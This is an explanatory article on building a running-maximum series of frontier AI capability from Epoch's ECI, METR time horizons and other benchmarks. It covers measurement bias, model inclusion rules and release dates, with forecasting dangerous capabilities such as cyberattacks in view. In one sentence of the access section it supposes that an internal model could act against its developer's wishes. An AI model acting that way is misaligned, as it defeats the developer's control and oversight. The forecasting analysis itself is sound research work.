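# Building a running-maximum series of AI capability from many developers' benchmark results

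## What a running-maximum capability series measures

A running-maximum capability series gives, for each date, the best score that any AI model from any developer had reached by then. Like the world record for the mile, it changes only when someone beats the previous best. Forecasters extend the series into the future to estimate when some model will be able to do a particular thing, often a dangerous one, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems.

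The series is built from a list of models, with a score, developer and release date for each. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is its result, either on one benchmark or on a scale that combines many. The developer is the company or laboratory that made the model. The release date is the day people outside the developer could first use the model, but this needs a rule for cases where some people get access before others. For example, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October.

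### The definition, with a small example

Write y_i for the score of model i and t_i for its release date. The running maximum at date t is

M(t) = the largest y_i among models with t_i ≤ t.

M(t) never falls. It stays flat between releases and rises only when a new model scores higher than every earlier one. Such a model is a record model, or "SOTA on release" in some sources, for "state of the art". Here are six invented models from three invented developers, all from the same year:

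| Release date | Model | Developer | Score | Running maximum | Record model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | A1 | Alder | 40 | 40 | yes |
| 2 March | B1 | Birch | 46 | 46 | yes |
| 20 April | C1 | Cedar | 43 | 46 | no |
| 15 June | A2 | Alder | 52 | 52 | yes |
| 1 August | C2 | Cedar | 58 | 58 | yes |
| 5 October | B2 | Birch | 55 | 58 | no |

C1 does not change the series because B1 had already scored higher. B2 does not change it either, although it is Birch's best model.

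Suppose that a model with a score of 54 could do serious harm in the wrong hands. The running maximum passes 54 on 1 August, with C2. Someone who followed only Birch would put the crossing on 5 October, and someone who followed only Alder would see no crossing all year. The running maximum crosses any threshold on the date the first developer crosses it.

A forecaster of dangerous capabilities may want a series that tracks the best model from any developer, because an attacker needs only one capable model and does not care who made it. The danger therefore begins when the first counted model (one that the forecaster's rules admit to the series) crosses the threshold. A forecaster asking when one company's next model will need stronger safeguards would more naturally use that company's own record.

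### Two scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a scale of general capability that Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates from the results of more than 50 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Epoch then sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. A single ECI value means nothing by itself, but a ten-point gap should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

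METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR staff fit a curve of success against task length and read off the point where the curve meets 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

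The two scales were roughly convertible when Epoch launched the ECI, and may still be. At that time, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. Both organisations already base trends on record models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) draws its trend line using only the models whose horizon exceeds every earlier one, and Epoch fits its ECI trends to the models that led on release.

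### How often the lead changes

A series covering all developers differs from any one company's series because the lead has passed between companies. Epoch AI has traced which model held the top ECI score on each day since 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models led after GPT-4 through June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest of these later leads was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

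Another Epoch AI table, with scores as of 1 September 2026, shows which companies were behind those changes. In this table too, 17 models after GPT-4 set a new record. OpenAI made twelve of them, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. The lead changed companies nine times, and the other eight times OpenAI beat its own record.

The table also shows how late a forecaster who follows the wrong company can be in seeing progress. OpenAI's o3 was the first model to pass 145 ECI points, a threshold chosen only for illustration, on 16 April 2025. Google DeepMind's models passed it 50 days later and Anthropic's 166 days later. Following a company's latest model instead of its best so far would have been even worse, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 161.7, on 23 April 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant, which scores 143.6, twelve days later.

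Up to September 2026, a forecaster who followed only OpenAI would have done nearly as well as one who followed every developer. OpenAI's own running maximum was never more than 2.8 points below the overall one, and the widest gap lasted only the 23 days in late 2025 when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led. But this strategy is chosen with hindsight, and it soon worked less well. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November 2026, five points above the previous high. OpenAI did not trail for long, since Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names its GPT-6.2 Astra beside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index.

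Which model leads also depends on the capability being measured. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the top of the general index, it also led in mathematics, but Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found it three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on the software engineering version of the scale. On the cybersecurity version, Mantell and Stewart put both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at 171 in October 2026. A forecaster who worries about one capability should therefore compute the maximum on a scale for that capability, if there are enough scores.

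Epoch ranks models by their central estimates and counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader. This weakens its history and everything built on it. In the September table, Claude 3 Opus ends GPT-4's long lead by 0.3 points, 126.5 to 126.2, but each model's 90% range is more than six points wide. Claude 3 Opus may have been the better model, but the scores are too uncertain to tell.

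### The true frontier and the measured one

Let θ_i be the true capability of model i on the chosen scale. The model's score is y_i = θ_i + e_i, where e_i is the measurement error. The true frontier at date t is the largest θ_i among all counted models released by t, whether or not anyone has tested them. Forecasters want to know this frontier, but they can compute only the measured frontier M(t), which is the largest y_i among the counted models released by t that have a score.

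Lee's comparison put GPT-6 Astra at 166, and Mantell and Stewart later gave it 169. A revision like that raises the measured frontier by three points even though no new model has appeared.

Two errors separate the measured frontier from the true one, and they push in opposite directions.

The measured frontier is the highest score so far among tested models, so leaving a model untested can lower the frontier or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. In the invented example, if every score is exact but nobody tests C2, the running maximum stays at 52 until 5 October, and the forecaster dates the crossing of 54 about nine weeks too late.

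Epoch AI's series leaves out some models that may have held the lead. Epoch requires results on at least four benchmarks before it gives a model an ECI score, and it cannot test models that a developer uses only internally. OpenAI released o1-pro, which Epoch describes as an enhanced version of o1, on 19 March 2025, while o1 still held the lead, but Epoch's data has no ECI score for o1-pro. If o1-pro was the stronger model, o1's lead lasted 92 days rather than 98, and the frontier was higher than the series shows for at least the six days until Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead. There may be a larger gap in spring 2026. Mantell and Stewart put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April, at 165 on the cybersecurity scale, three points above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from the same month, but the general table of 1 September has no row for Mythos Preview.

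Noise in the scores pushes the measured frontier up, even though a score is as likely to be too low as too high. A lucky high score enters the series and stays there until another model beats it, whereas an unlucky low score usually has no effect because another model scored higher. Suppose in the example that C2's true capability is 53 but it scored 58 by luck, and that B2's score of 55 is exact. B2 is then the first model truly past 54, in October, and the crossing appears in the series nine weeks too early.

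Whenever each model's measurement error averages zero, the measured maximum is, on average, at or above the true maximum. It can never be lower than the measured score of the truly best model, which is right on average, and it is sometimes higher because another model scores above that by chance. The size of the gap depends on how noisy the scores are and how many models are close to the top.

The noise can amount to ten percentage points. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions. Epoch ran the same model on it 16 times and got a mean of 55%, with a standard error of three points. Epoch attributes the difference to test settings. Anyone building a series from such reports has to choose between the figures, and always taking the higher one would add a further upward bias.

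The uncertainty has been wider at the top of the time-horizon scale. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) discusses METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. This more than doubled the previous record of about five hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5, but the bottom of the range is barely above that record. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the specific number literally because the benchmark had few very long tasks and the model was already succeeding at most of the tasks there were.

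The two errors may offset each other on a given date, but nothing makes them equal in size. Missing scores distort the recent end of a series most, because testers have had the least time to evaluate those models. The median lead lasts seven weeks, so a model can take the top and lose it before testers have finished with it. Testing more models fills in missing scores, but each added model that scores near the top is also another chance for a lucky score to set the record.

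## Choosing data sources and putting scores on one scale

The running maximum is calculated from each model's score, which can vary depending on who tests the model and how. Scores come from four kinds of source: a benchmark hub's own tests, leaderboards kept by benchmark authors, developers' reports on their own models, and rankings by preference. A benchmark hub is a database of many models' scores on many benchmarks, usually drawn from more than one of these sources.

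Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks that feed the ECI, which covers 264 models. For its hub, Epoch runs 13 of these benchmarks itself and takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and for the other 14 from developers.

### What differs between sources

A team that runs every model itself can keep the prompts, tools and marking the same. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, does this for the nine tests in its Intelligence Index, but some conditions still differ between models. A reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, may produce as much text as its developer allows, while other models must stop at 16,384 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Some tests include images for models that accept them and give the rest only text. A model can take up to 500 turns on each task in AA-Briefcase, a test of office projects, but only 50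 in AutomationBench-AA, a test of routine business workflows. These limits apply to turns and text, not money, so the same task can cost more to run with an expensive model.

The series also needs a rule for models tested more than once on the same benchmark. Artificial Analysis averages repeated attempts, so a lucky run counts for no more than an unlucky one. Epoch AI keeps a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as thinking effort, if the versions share a name and a release date. Epoch's rule suits forecasts of dangerous capabilities because an attacker can also pick the best setting. But the score does not show how much that setting cost, and picking the best of several noisy results biases scores upward.

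Outside leaderboards vary more. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the outside scores on Epoch's hub generally come from different scaffolds for different models. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and feeds the results back to it, and a good one can raise a score without changing the model. Epoch leaves out entries tuned to one benchmark, such as the many special scaffolds for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. This makes sense for a general index, because one tuned result would misrepresent the model. Someone forecasting cyberattacks might want to include those entries, since attackers can build special scaffolds too.

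Developers choose which of their own results to publish. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that they may pick flattering ones, but says that Epoch's own tests and independent leaderboards reduce this bias because they report results whatever the outcome. Of the 14 benchmarks for which Epoch uses developers' results, 13 date from 2022 or earlier, so any bias from them mostly affects the early part of a series. The exception is Cybench, a 2024 test of hacking skill, so a cybersecurity series relies more on developers' results than a general one does.

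In a preference ranking, a judge compares two models' answers and picks the better one. A statistical fit then turns the wins and losses into ratings, as the Elo system does for chess players. LMArena, a public ranking site, uses human judges, while Artificial Analysis uses a panel of AI models for AA-Briefcase. AA-Briefcase ratings give credit for analysis and presentation as well as for completing the task. This is reasonable for office work but makes the ratings a poor guide to danger, because an attack can succeed without looking professional.

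Ratings of this kind have no maximum, and Epoch leaves them out because its method requires scores between 0% and 100%. Artificial Analysis instead converts the AA-Briefcase rating by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%. It also freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so old points in a series don't move as new opponents arrive. But it may change the conversion as models improve, and readers would then have to recompute the earlier points.

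A hub's own runs are the best default for a running maximum, because a new record is then more likely to come from a better model than from better test conditions. If only mixed sources exist, a forecaster should rank them before looking at the scores, because otherwise it is too easy to find a reason to prefer the source with the higher score.

### Why one benchmark rarely suffices

Using a single benchmark, run by a single team, would avoid most of these problems, but benchmarks saturate, meaning that the leading models all score too close to the top for the benchmark to distinguish them. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. The running maximum then flattens just below 100% while capability continues to grow, and a forecaster who knows only that series would think progress had stopped.

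A benchmark can't reliably rank models that all score near 0% or near 100% on it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that OpenAI's first GPT and its successor, GPT-2, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense language understanding. No single test covers the whole range of capability, so a series that runs for several years has to link several tests.

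### From benchmark scores to the ECI

The ECI does this with an item response model, which estimates the AI models' ability and the benchmarks' difficulty together. Educational testers developed the method for students who had sat different exams. They usually apply it to individual questions, but Epoch treats each benchmark's average as one result because the answers to individual questions are often unavailable.

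Before the fit, Epoch AI rescales scores so that 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means the best result possible. If s is the raw score, g the score from random guessing and c the highest achievable score, the calculation is

rescaled score = (s − g) / (c − g).

On a test with four options per question, guessing earns 25%, so a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 60%. Faulty questions lower the ceiling c. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and 40% of those in Tier 4, the hardest. If no model can score on a faulty question, a model that solved every sound problem would have scored only 57% on Tiers 1–3 and 60% on Tier 4. A raw 40% on Tiers 1–3 therefore becomes 40/57, or about 70%. If a model has taken both the old version and the corrected one, Epoch uses only the corrected score.

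The fit then assumes that every benchmark follows an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it as

performance = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises from there.

Two benchmarks on the list happen to have the same difficulty, 145.4, and very different slopes. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has one of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, C − D is 4.6. On WeirdML, a(C − D) is 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.368, and the predicted score is 1/(1 + exp(−0.368)), or 59%. On ARC-AGI the product is 0.966 and the prediction is 72%. The same calculation for equal steps in capability gives:

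| Capability (ECI) | Predicted WeirdML score | Predicted ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 24% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

(Epoch prints 25% for ARC-AGI at 140. The difference comes from rounding the slope.)

Capability rises by ten points in each row, but the gain on ARC-AGI shrinks from 48 percentage points to 24 and then to about 4. For GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, the curve predicts ARC-AGI scores of 99.3% and 99.8%, so close that a few questions could reverse their order. WeirdML is less sensitive than ARC-AGI near a capability of 145, but it remains sensitive at higher capabilities and would still separate these two models by about four points.

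Models that have taken more than one test tie the benchmarks together. Suppose that an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 0.1, and that model P scores 90% on the old one and 20% on the new one. Turning the formula round gives

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / a.

P is therefore 22 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 14 points below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 36 points harder. Model Q was tested only on the old benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model R was tested only on the new benchmark and scored 60%, which puts it 4 points above that benchmark's difficulty. R is therefore about 40 points ahead of Q, though they have no benchmark in common.

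That comparison depends entirely on P. If P had scored 92% on the old test instead of 90%, the gap between Q and R would grow by about 2.5 points. Real fits are safer because many models link each pair of benchmarks, and because Epoch gives no ECI to a model with too few scores. According to replies under Epoch's launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index includes old, now saturated benchmarks such as MMLU and WinoGrande to extend the series backwards. These benchmarks don't help rank today's best models, but they connect those models to GPT-4 and earlier ones through the models in between.

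The newest benchmarks are the least securely linked to the common scale. Few models do well on them at first, so most scores fall on the flat bottom of the curve, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that the fit probably overstates their difficulty. Those difficulty estimates change as better models take the tests. Because Epoch fits all models and benchmarks together, a model's ECI can then change even if nobody has retested it.

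The fit still leaves the zero point and the size of a unit open. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch settles both by fixing two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If r is a model's raw value from the fit,

ECI = 130 + 20 × (r − r for Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (r for GPT-5 − r for Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

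The anchors' scores are fixed by definition, so they have no error range on this scale. Their uncertainty shows up in the other models' scores instead, and it grows with distance from the anchors. Claude Fable 5.2 is 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than twice the distance between the anchors. If the fit made the raw gap between the anchors 5% too small, Fable 5.2's score of 174 would be about two points too high. A running maximum that is far above the anchors is therefore least certain at its recent end, the part forecasters most want to rely on.

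### The Bayesian fit

The original method chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared errors plus a small penalty on extreme values. An error of five percentage points counted the same on an erratic benchmark as on a precise one, and the same near 100% as near 50%. Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry replaced this method with a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says the benefits are better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models.

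A Bayesian fit begins with a range of plausible values for each unknown and uses the data to work out which of them remain plausible. Epoch AI keeps the S-shaped curve but treats each observed score as a random draw around the predicted score μ. The draw comes from a beta distribution, a family of probability curves that lie entirely between 0 and 1, which rules out impossible scores such as 104%. Its two parameters are μφ and (1 − μ)φ, where φ = (1 − 4σ²)/(4σ²) and σ is the benchmark's own noise level. This makes the standard deviation of a score

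2σ√(μ(1 − μ)).

The fit estimates σ separately for each benchmark, so a noisy benchmark has less influence than a precise one. With a σ of 0.1, scores scatter by about 10 percentage points around a prediction of 50% and 2 points around a prediction of 99%.

Less scatter near the ceiling does not mean more knowledge about the model. The curve is so flat there that a small change in score stands for a large change in capability. Dividing the standard deviation by the steepness of the curve, aμ(1 − μ), gives an uncertainty in capability of 2σ / (a√(μ(1 − μ))). For ARC-AGI with a σ of 0.1 this is about 2 ECI points at a predicted score of 50% and almost 10 points at 99%. (The σ is only for illustration.)

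*A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simpler toy model to make the same point about FrontierMath Tier 4. In that model, a score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The model assumes the same scatter at every score. If the scatter shrank between 50% and 95%, as it does in Epoch's model, the uncertainty would slightly more than double instead of growing fivefold. Estimates of how quickly a benchmark loses precision near the top therefore depend partly on the assumed scatter, and few AI models have scored high enough to test that assumption.

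Epoch does the fit by drawing thousands of complete sets of values, each consistent with the data. A model's ECI is the average of its capability over these draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. If the statistical model is right, the true value has a 90% chance of lying in that interval. The fit starts by treating capabilities across a very wide range as equally plausible, so it doesn't pull a model that came top by luck back towards its rivals. Benchmarks' slopes and noise levels, however, do influence one another. Estimates for a new benchmark with few scores start at values typical of the other benchmarks and move away from them as its data accumulate.

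Counting the draws in which one model outscores another also gives the probability that it is more capable. Bogaart and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra had a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A table of running maxima would show Astra ahead of both, but not that its lead over Opus 5.5 was much less certain. The update moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, so it matters more for the error ranges than for the shape of the series.

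The beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch first changes any score above 0.999 to 0.999 and any score below 0.001 to 0.001. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the choice of limit affects the results. On the S-shaped curve alone, an ARC-AGI score of 0.999 corresponds to an ECI of 178, and a score of 0.99 to 167. A model's other scores would offset much of that difference in the full fit, but perfect scores are most common among the best models, which set the running maximum. Anyone who repeats the fit should try more than one limit and check whether the record models change.

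### The dispute over a single scale

All this assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. The best evidence for this is that one number predicts both benchmark scores and METR's time horizons fairly well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared its predicted scores with the actual ones. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for, was 0.81. The same capability scale predicted the logarithm of the time horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for 18 individual benchmarks. Epoch has since added the time horizons to the benchmarks in the ECI, so repeating that comparison with today's index would be partly circular.

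The errors that remain follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Greg Burnham of Epoch found that two patterns explained most of the variation in much the same data. One was roughly general capability. He called the other "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models. Such specialisation would help explain how GPT-6 Astra could lead in mathematics but trail Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

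Critics also object to the units. With its S-shaped curve, Epoch assumes that a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark is the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Another curve of similar shape could fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently. Epoch also assumes that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from being shifted or stretched, although a set of puzzles and a month-long programming project need not behave alike. If the critics are right, the ECI shows which of two models is better, but not by how much.

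Epoch AI says the ECI scale is linear, so equal gaps in score represent equal gains in capability, but it does not claim that other things people care about rise in proportion to the ECI. Time horizons do not, since they have multiplied with each gain of a few points.

This objection is weak against the historical record but much stronger against a long extrapolation. The running maximum uses only the order of the scores, so if every score y is replaced by f(y), where f is any function that always increases, the same models set records on the same dates. The date on which the series crossed a past threshold also stays the same, provided that the threshold is converted too. The units matter when a forecaster extends the series into the future. A straight line in ECI points is a curve in time horizons, so a forecaster who drew a straight line through the time horizons instead would get a different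 date for the same threshold.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the order. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says that its set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and the current list also has a lot of coding. There is no neutral way to count the tests, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves gives it about twice the weight even though the questions are the same. FrontierMath has four entries in the current fit (the old and corrected versions of both Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4), and a model can have scores in at most two of them. Judging by their names, only two of the 59 benchmarks, Cybench and ExploitBench, test hacking.

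The choice of benchmarks may also distort the measured speed of progress. Benchmark authors write tests that are hard but not impossible for today's models, and companies train their models to do well on the tests that people watch. When reasoning models arrived in late 2024, many new benchmarks tested the long chains of reasoning that those models were best at. Part of the apparent acceleration around that time could therefore come from a change in what the index measures. Epoch's best reply is that METR's time horizons began growing faster at about the same time. But METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, which reward the same skills, so the agreement doesn't rule out this explanation.

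An obvious remedy is to give each model several capabilities. With two, the curve becomes

performance = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ − d))),

where C₁ might stand for reasoning and C₂ for long practical tasks, a₁ and a₂ are the weights that a benchmark puts on each, and d sets its difficulty. This can represent a model that is excellent at science questions and mediocre at office work. Each added axis needs another estimate for every model and every benchmark, though, and the data are thin. The 2025 paper had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Several quite different sets of axes can fit such a table equally well, and the analyst then has to add assumptions to choose between them, for example that each new version of a model is probably better than the last. A version with several axes also has no overall running maximum. It has one for each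 axis, perhaps with a different company in the lead on each.

Separate indexes for separate fields are a simpler compromise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* recommends that users with particular interests build them by running the same method on a chosen set of benchmarks or by giving the relevant ones more weight. Epoch's software engineering and cybersecurity scales are examples. The main obstacle is again data, because each field needs enough benchmarks and enough models tested on several of them.

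### One benchmark or an index for a dangerous capability

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when some model will be able to break into well-defended computer systems. A single benchmark is the better choice if its tasks closely resemble the attack in question, the leading models still score well below the ceiling, and one team has tested most of them in the same way. Its great advantage is that a threshold such as completing half of the intrusions unaided directly describes an ability. A score of 170 on the ECI does so only once someone has worked out what models at that level can do.

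Specialised models strengthen the case for a direct test. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. A model trained only for hacking might never set a record on the general index, so a forecaster who watched only that index could miss the first dangerous model.

The forecaster should still not fit a straight line to the raw percentages, because their trend must flatten as it approaches 100%. Converting each rescaled score s to ln(s / (1 − s)) first removes much of this flattening. This amounts to applying the ECI method to one benchmark, with its difficulty fixed at 0 and its slope at 1. The conversion cannot recover information that the test no longer provides, so a score of 98% remains a poor basis for a forecast.

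An index is better when the forecast has to reach further ahead than the benchmark will last, or when too few models have taken the relevant test. A forecaster can also use an index and a benchmark together. If the hacking benchmark is part of the index, its fitted curve converts a threshold score p into a capability, C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / a. With WeirdML's values in place of a hacking test's, a threshold of 80% corresponds to an ECI of 162.7, or 152 with ARC-AGI's steeper slope. The forecaster can then estimate when the general series will pass that level.

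That conversion is only as reliable as the link between the general scale and the dangerous skill. The forecaster should check whether one company's models regularly beat their predicted scores on the hacking test, as Claude models did on SWE-bench Verified, because such a company could cross the threshold before the general index reaches the converted level. If the direct test and the index disagree about models that have taken both, the forecaster should usually trust the direct test, unless a low score comes from the test conditions. For example, Artificial Analysis gives no credit for an AutomationBench-AA task if the model breaks one of the task's rules. This scoring is sensible for choosing an office assistant, but it would understate what the model could do for an attacker.

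## Deciding which models count

Two forecasters can draw different running maxima from the same table of scores because they count different models. If one leaves out a model that only a few companies may use, and the other leaves out expensive versions, they can get different dates for the same threshold. Both may be right, since they may be answering different questions. But unless they write down their rules, readers can't tell whether a later change in the series came from AI progress or from a change in which models they count.

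### Who has access

A new model usually goes first to the developer's staff, then perhaps to selected partners, and then to anyone who signs up. Some developers also publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone with the right hardware can download and run it.

The simplest rule is to count a model once the public can use it. The release date is then fairly easy to check, and independent testers can usually test the model themselves. This rule suits forecasts about ordinary criminals, who are limited to models they can buy.

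Counting every model that exists suits forecasts of dangers that begin inside the developer. An employee could misuse an internal model, a spy could steal its weights, or the model itself could act against its developer's wishes. But outsiders hear about some internal models months late and never hear about others, so a series under this rule is only a minimum, and the true frontier may be well above it.

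An earlier Epoch AI analysis of ECI trends, which reached back to December 2021, included unreleased models in its running maximum. It lists the first three of its 17 record models as unreleased: DeepMind's Gopher, Google's GLaM, and Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and Nvidia. If only publicly accessible models counted, OpenAI's InstructGPT would have held the record at the end of January 2022 with 104.6 points, instead of Megatron-Turing NLG with 110.0. Both rules give the same record from 15 March 2022, the table's date for GPT-3.5, which scored higher than all of these models.

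Counting only downloadable models gives a lower series. Up to the end of June 2026, the best model that Epoch AI lists as having open weights is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. It scores 152.0 in the September 2026 table, compared with 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, released a week earlier. The series for all public models passed 152.0 on 18 November 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro, so the downloadable series was about seven months behind. The downloadable series is still worth tracking separately, because developers can't recall downloaded weights and users can train the safeguards out of them.

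Public access also varies. Many developers offer an API, which lets other software send requests to the model, but some models are available only through the developer's app. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, from August 2025, was one of these, and Epoch's data have no ECI score for it. A forecaster worried about automated attacks might count only models with an API, since typing thousands of requests into an app is slow. For most other purposes, either kind of access should be enough.

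### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but limited access to selected organisations. Anthropic had used an early version internally since 24 February, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a third-party summary of the model's system card (the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks). Outside partners could use the model only for defensive cybersecurity, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic had never before published a model's system card without putting the model on general sale.

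Mythos Preview therefore enters the series on 24 February if all existing models count, in April if partner access is enough, and never if models must be public. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June, 15 weeks after Mythos Preview became available internally.

It is unclear how far Mythos Preview would raise the general series. Epoch AI's table of model versions lists an early version, but without an ECI score, developer or release date. Anthropic computed a score using its own adaptation of the ECI. According to the companion notes on Epoch AI, that adaptation covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, and few results link the internal data to the public data. The scores are not directly comparable, so a forecaster should not add Anthropic's number to the public series.

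People also disagree about what Anthropic's figures mean. *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that Anthropic appears to have made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi sees no break in the trend after accounting for the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models, but considers that renewed ability a break in itself.

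The evidence on cybersecurity is better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, published in June 2026, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index like the ECI. Most of these benchmarks test how well a model can build an exploit, which turns a software flaw into a working attack. The paper found that Mythos was a major advance, about seven months ahead of the trend. On Mantell and Stewart's later cybersecurity scores, counting Mythos Preview raises the running maximum for April 2026 by three points. The series without Mythos Preview was better for estimating what criminals could do that month, provided that nobody leaked access. Defenders had more reason to watch the series that included it, since it showed what attackers might soon have.

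It isn't obvious which model a Claude Fable 5 score belongs to, because Anthropic's safeguards flag some requests and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 may then answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that testers who used the API got a refusal to each flagged request and could either retry it on Opus 4.8 or count the task as a failure. Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. Testers had to choose between a "pure" evaluation, which tries to measure Fable 5 alone, and a "practical" one, which includes the refusals and replacements.

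Suppose Fable 5 could solve 90% of the flagged tasks and Opus 4.8 could solve 75%. If the safeguards flag 8% of all tasks, accepting Opus 4.8's answers lowers the total score by 1.2 percentage points, and counting refusals as failures lowers it by 7.2. On a hacking benchmark, the safeguards would probably flag many more tasks, which would widen the gap. A series that tracks what the public can use should take the practical score, and one that tracks what exists should take the pure score.

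### Release dates and previews

Developers often announce a model before anyone outside can use it. Epoch AI gives 20 December 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3 and 16 April 2025 as its release date, 117 days later. If the series used announcement dates, o3 would have taken the record from o1 after three days, Gemini 2.5 Pro would never have held it, and the series would have passed 145 points in December instead of April. But o3's score comes from the model OpenAI released in April, which may have differed from the one it announced. The release date is safer because the date and the score then belong to the same model.

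Even access dates can be uncertain. Epoch AI gives three different dates for the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in three datasets. Its history of record holders uses 25 March, when Google DeepMind released an experimental version. Its September 2026 table uses 31 March, the date of a preview version, and its earlier trend analysis uses 9 April. Gemini 2.5 Pro led until o3 was released on 16 April, so it held the record for 22, 16 or 7 days, depending on the date used.

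Version names are an unreliable source for release dates. The full name of Claude Opus 4.5 contains the date 1 November 2025, but Anthropic released the model on 24 November. For Claude 3 Opus, Epoch AI lists a release date of 29 February 2024, which matches the date in the model's full name, but a publication date of 4 March. If the public first got the model on 4 March, GPT-4 led for 356 days rather than 352.

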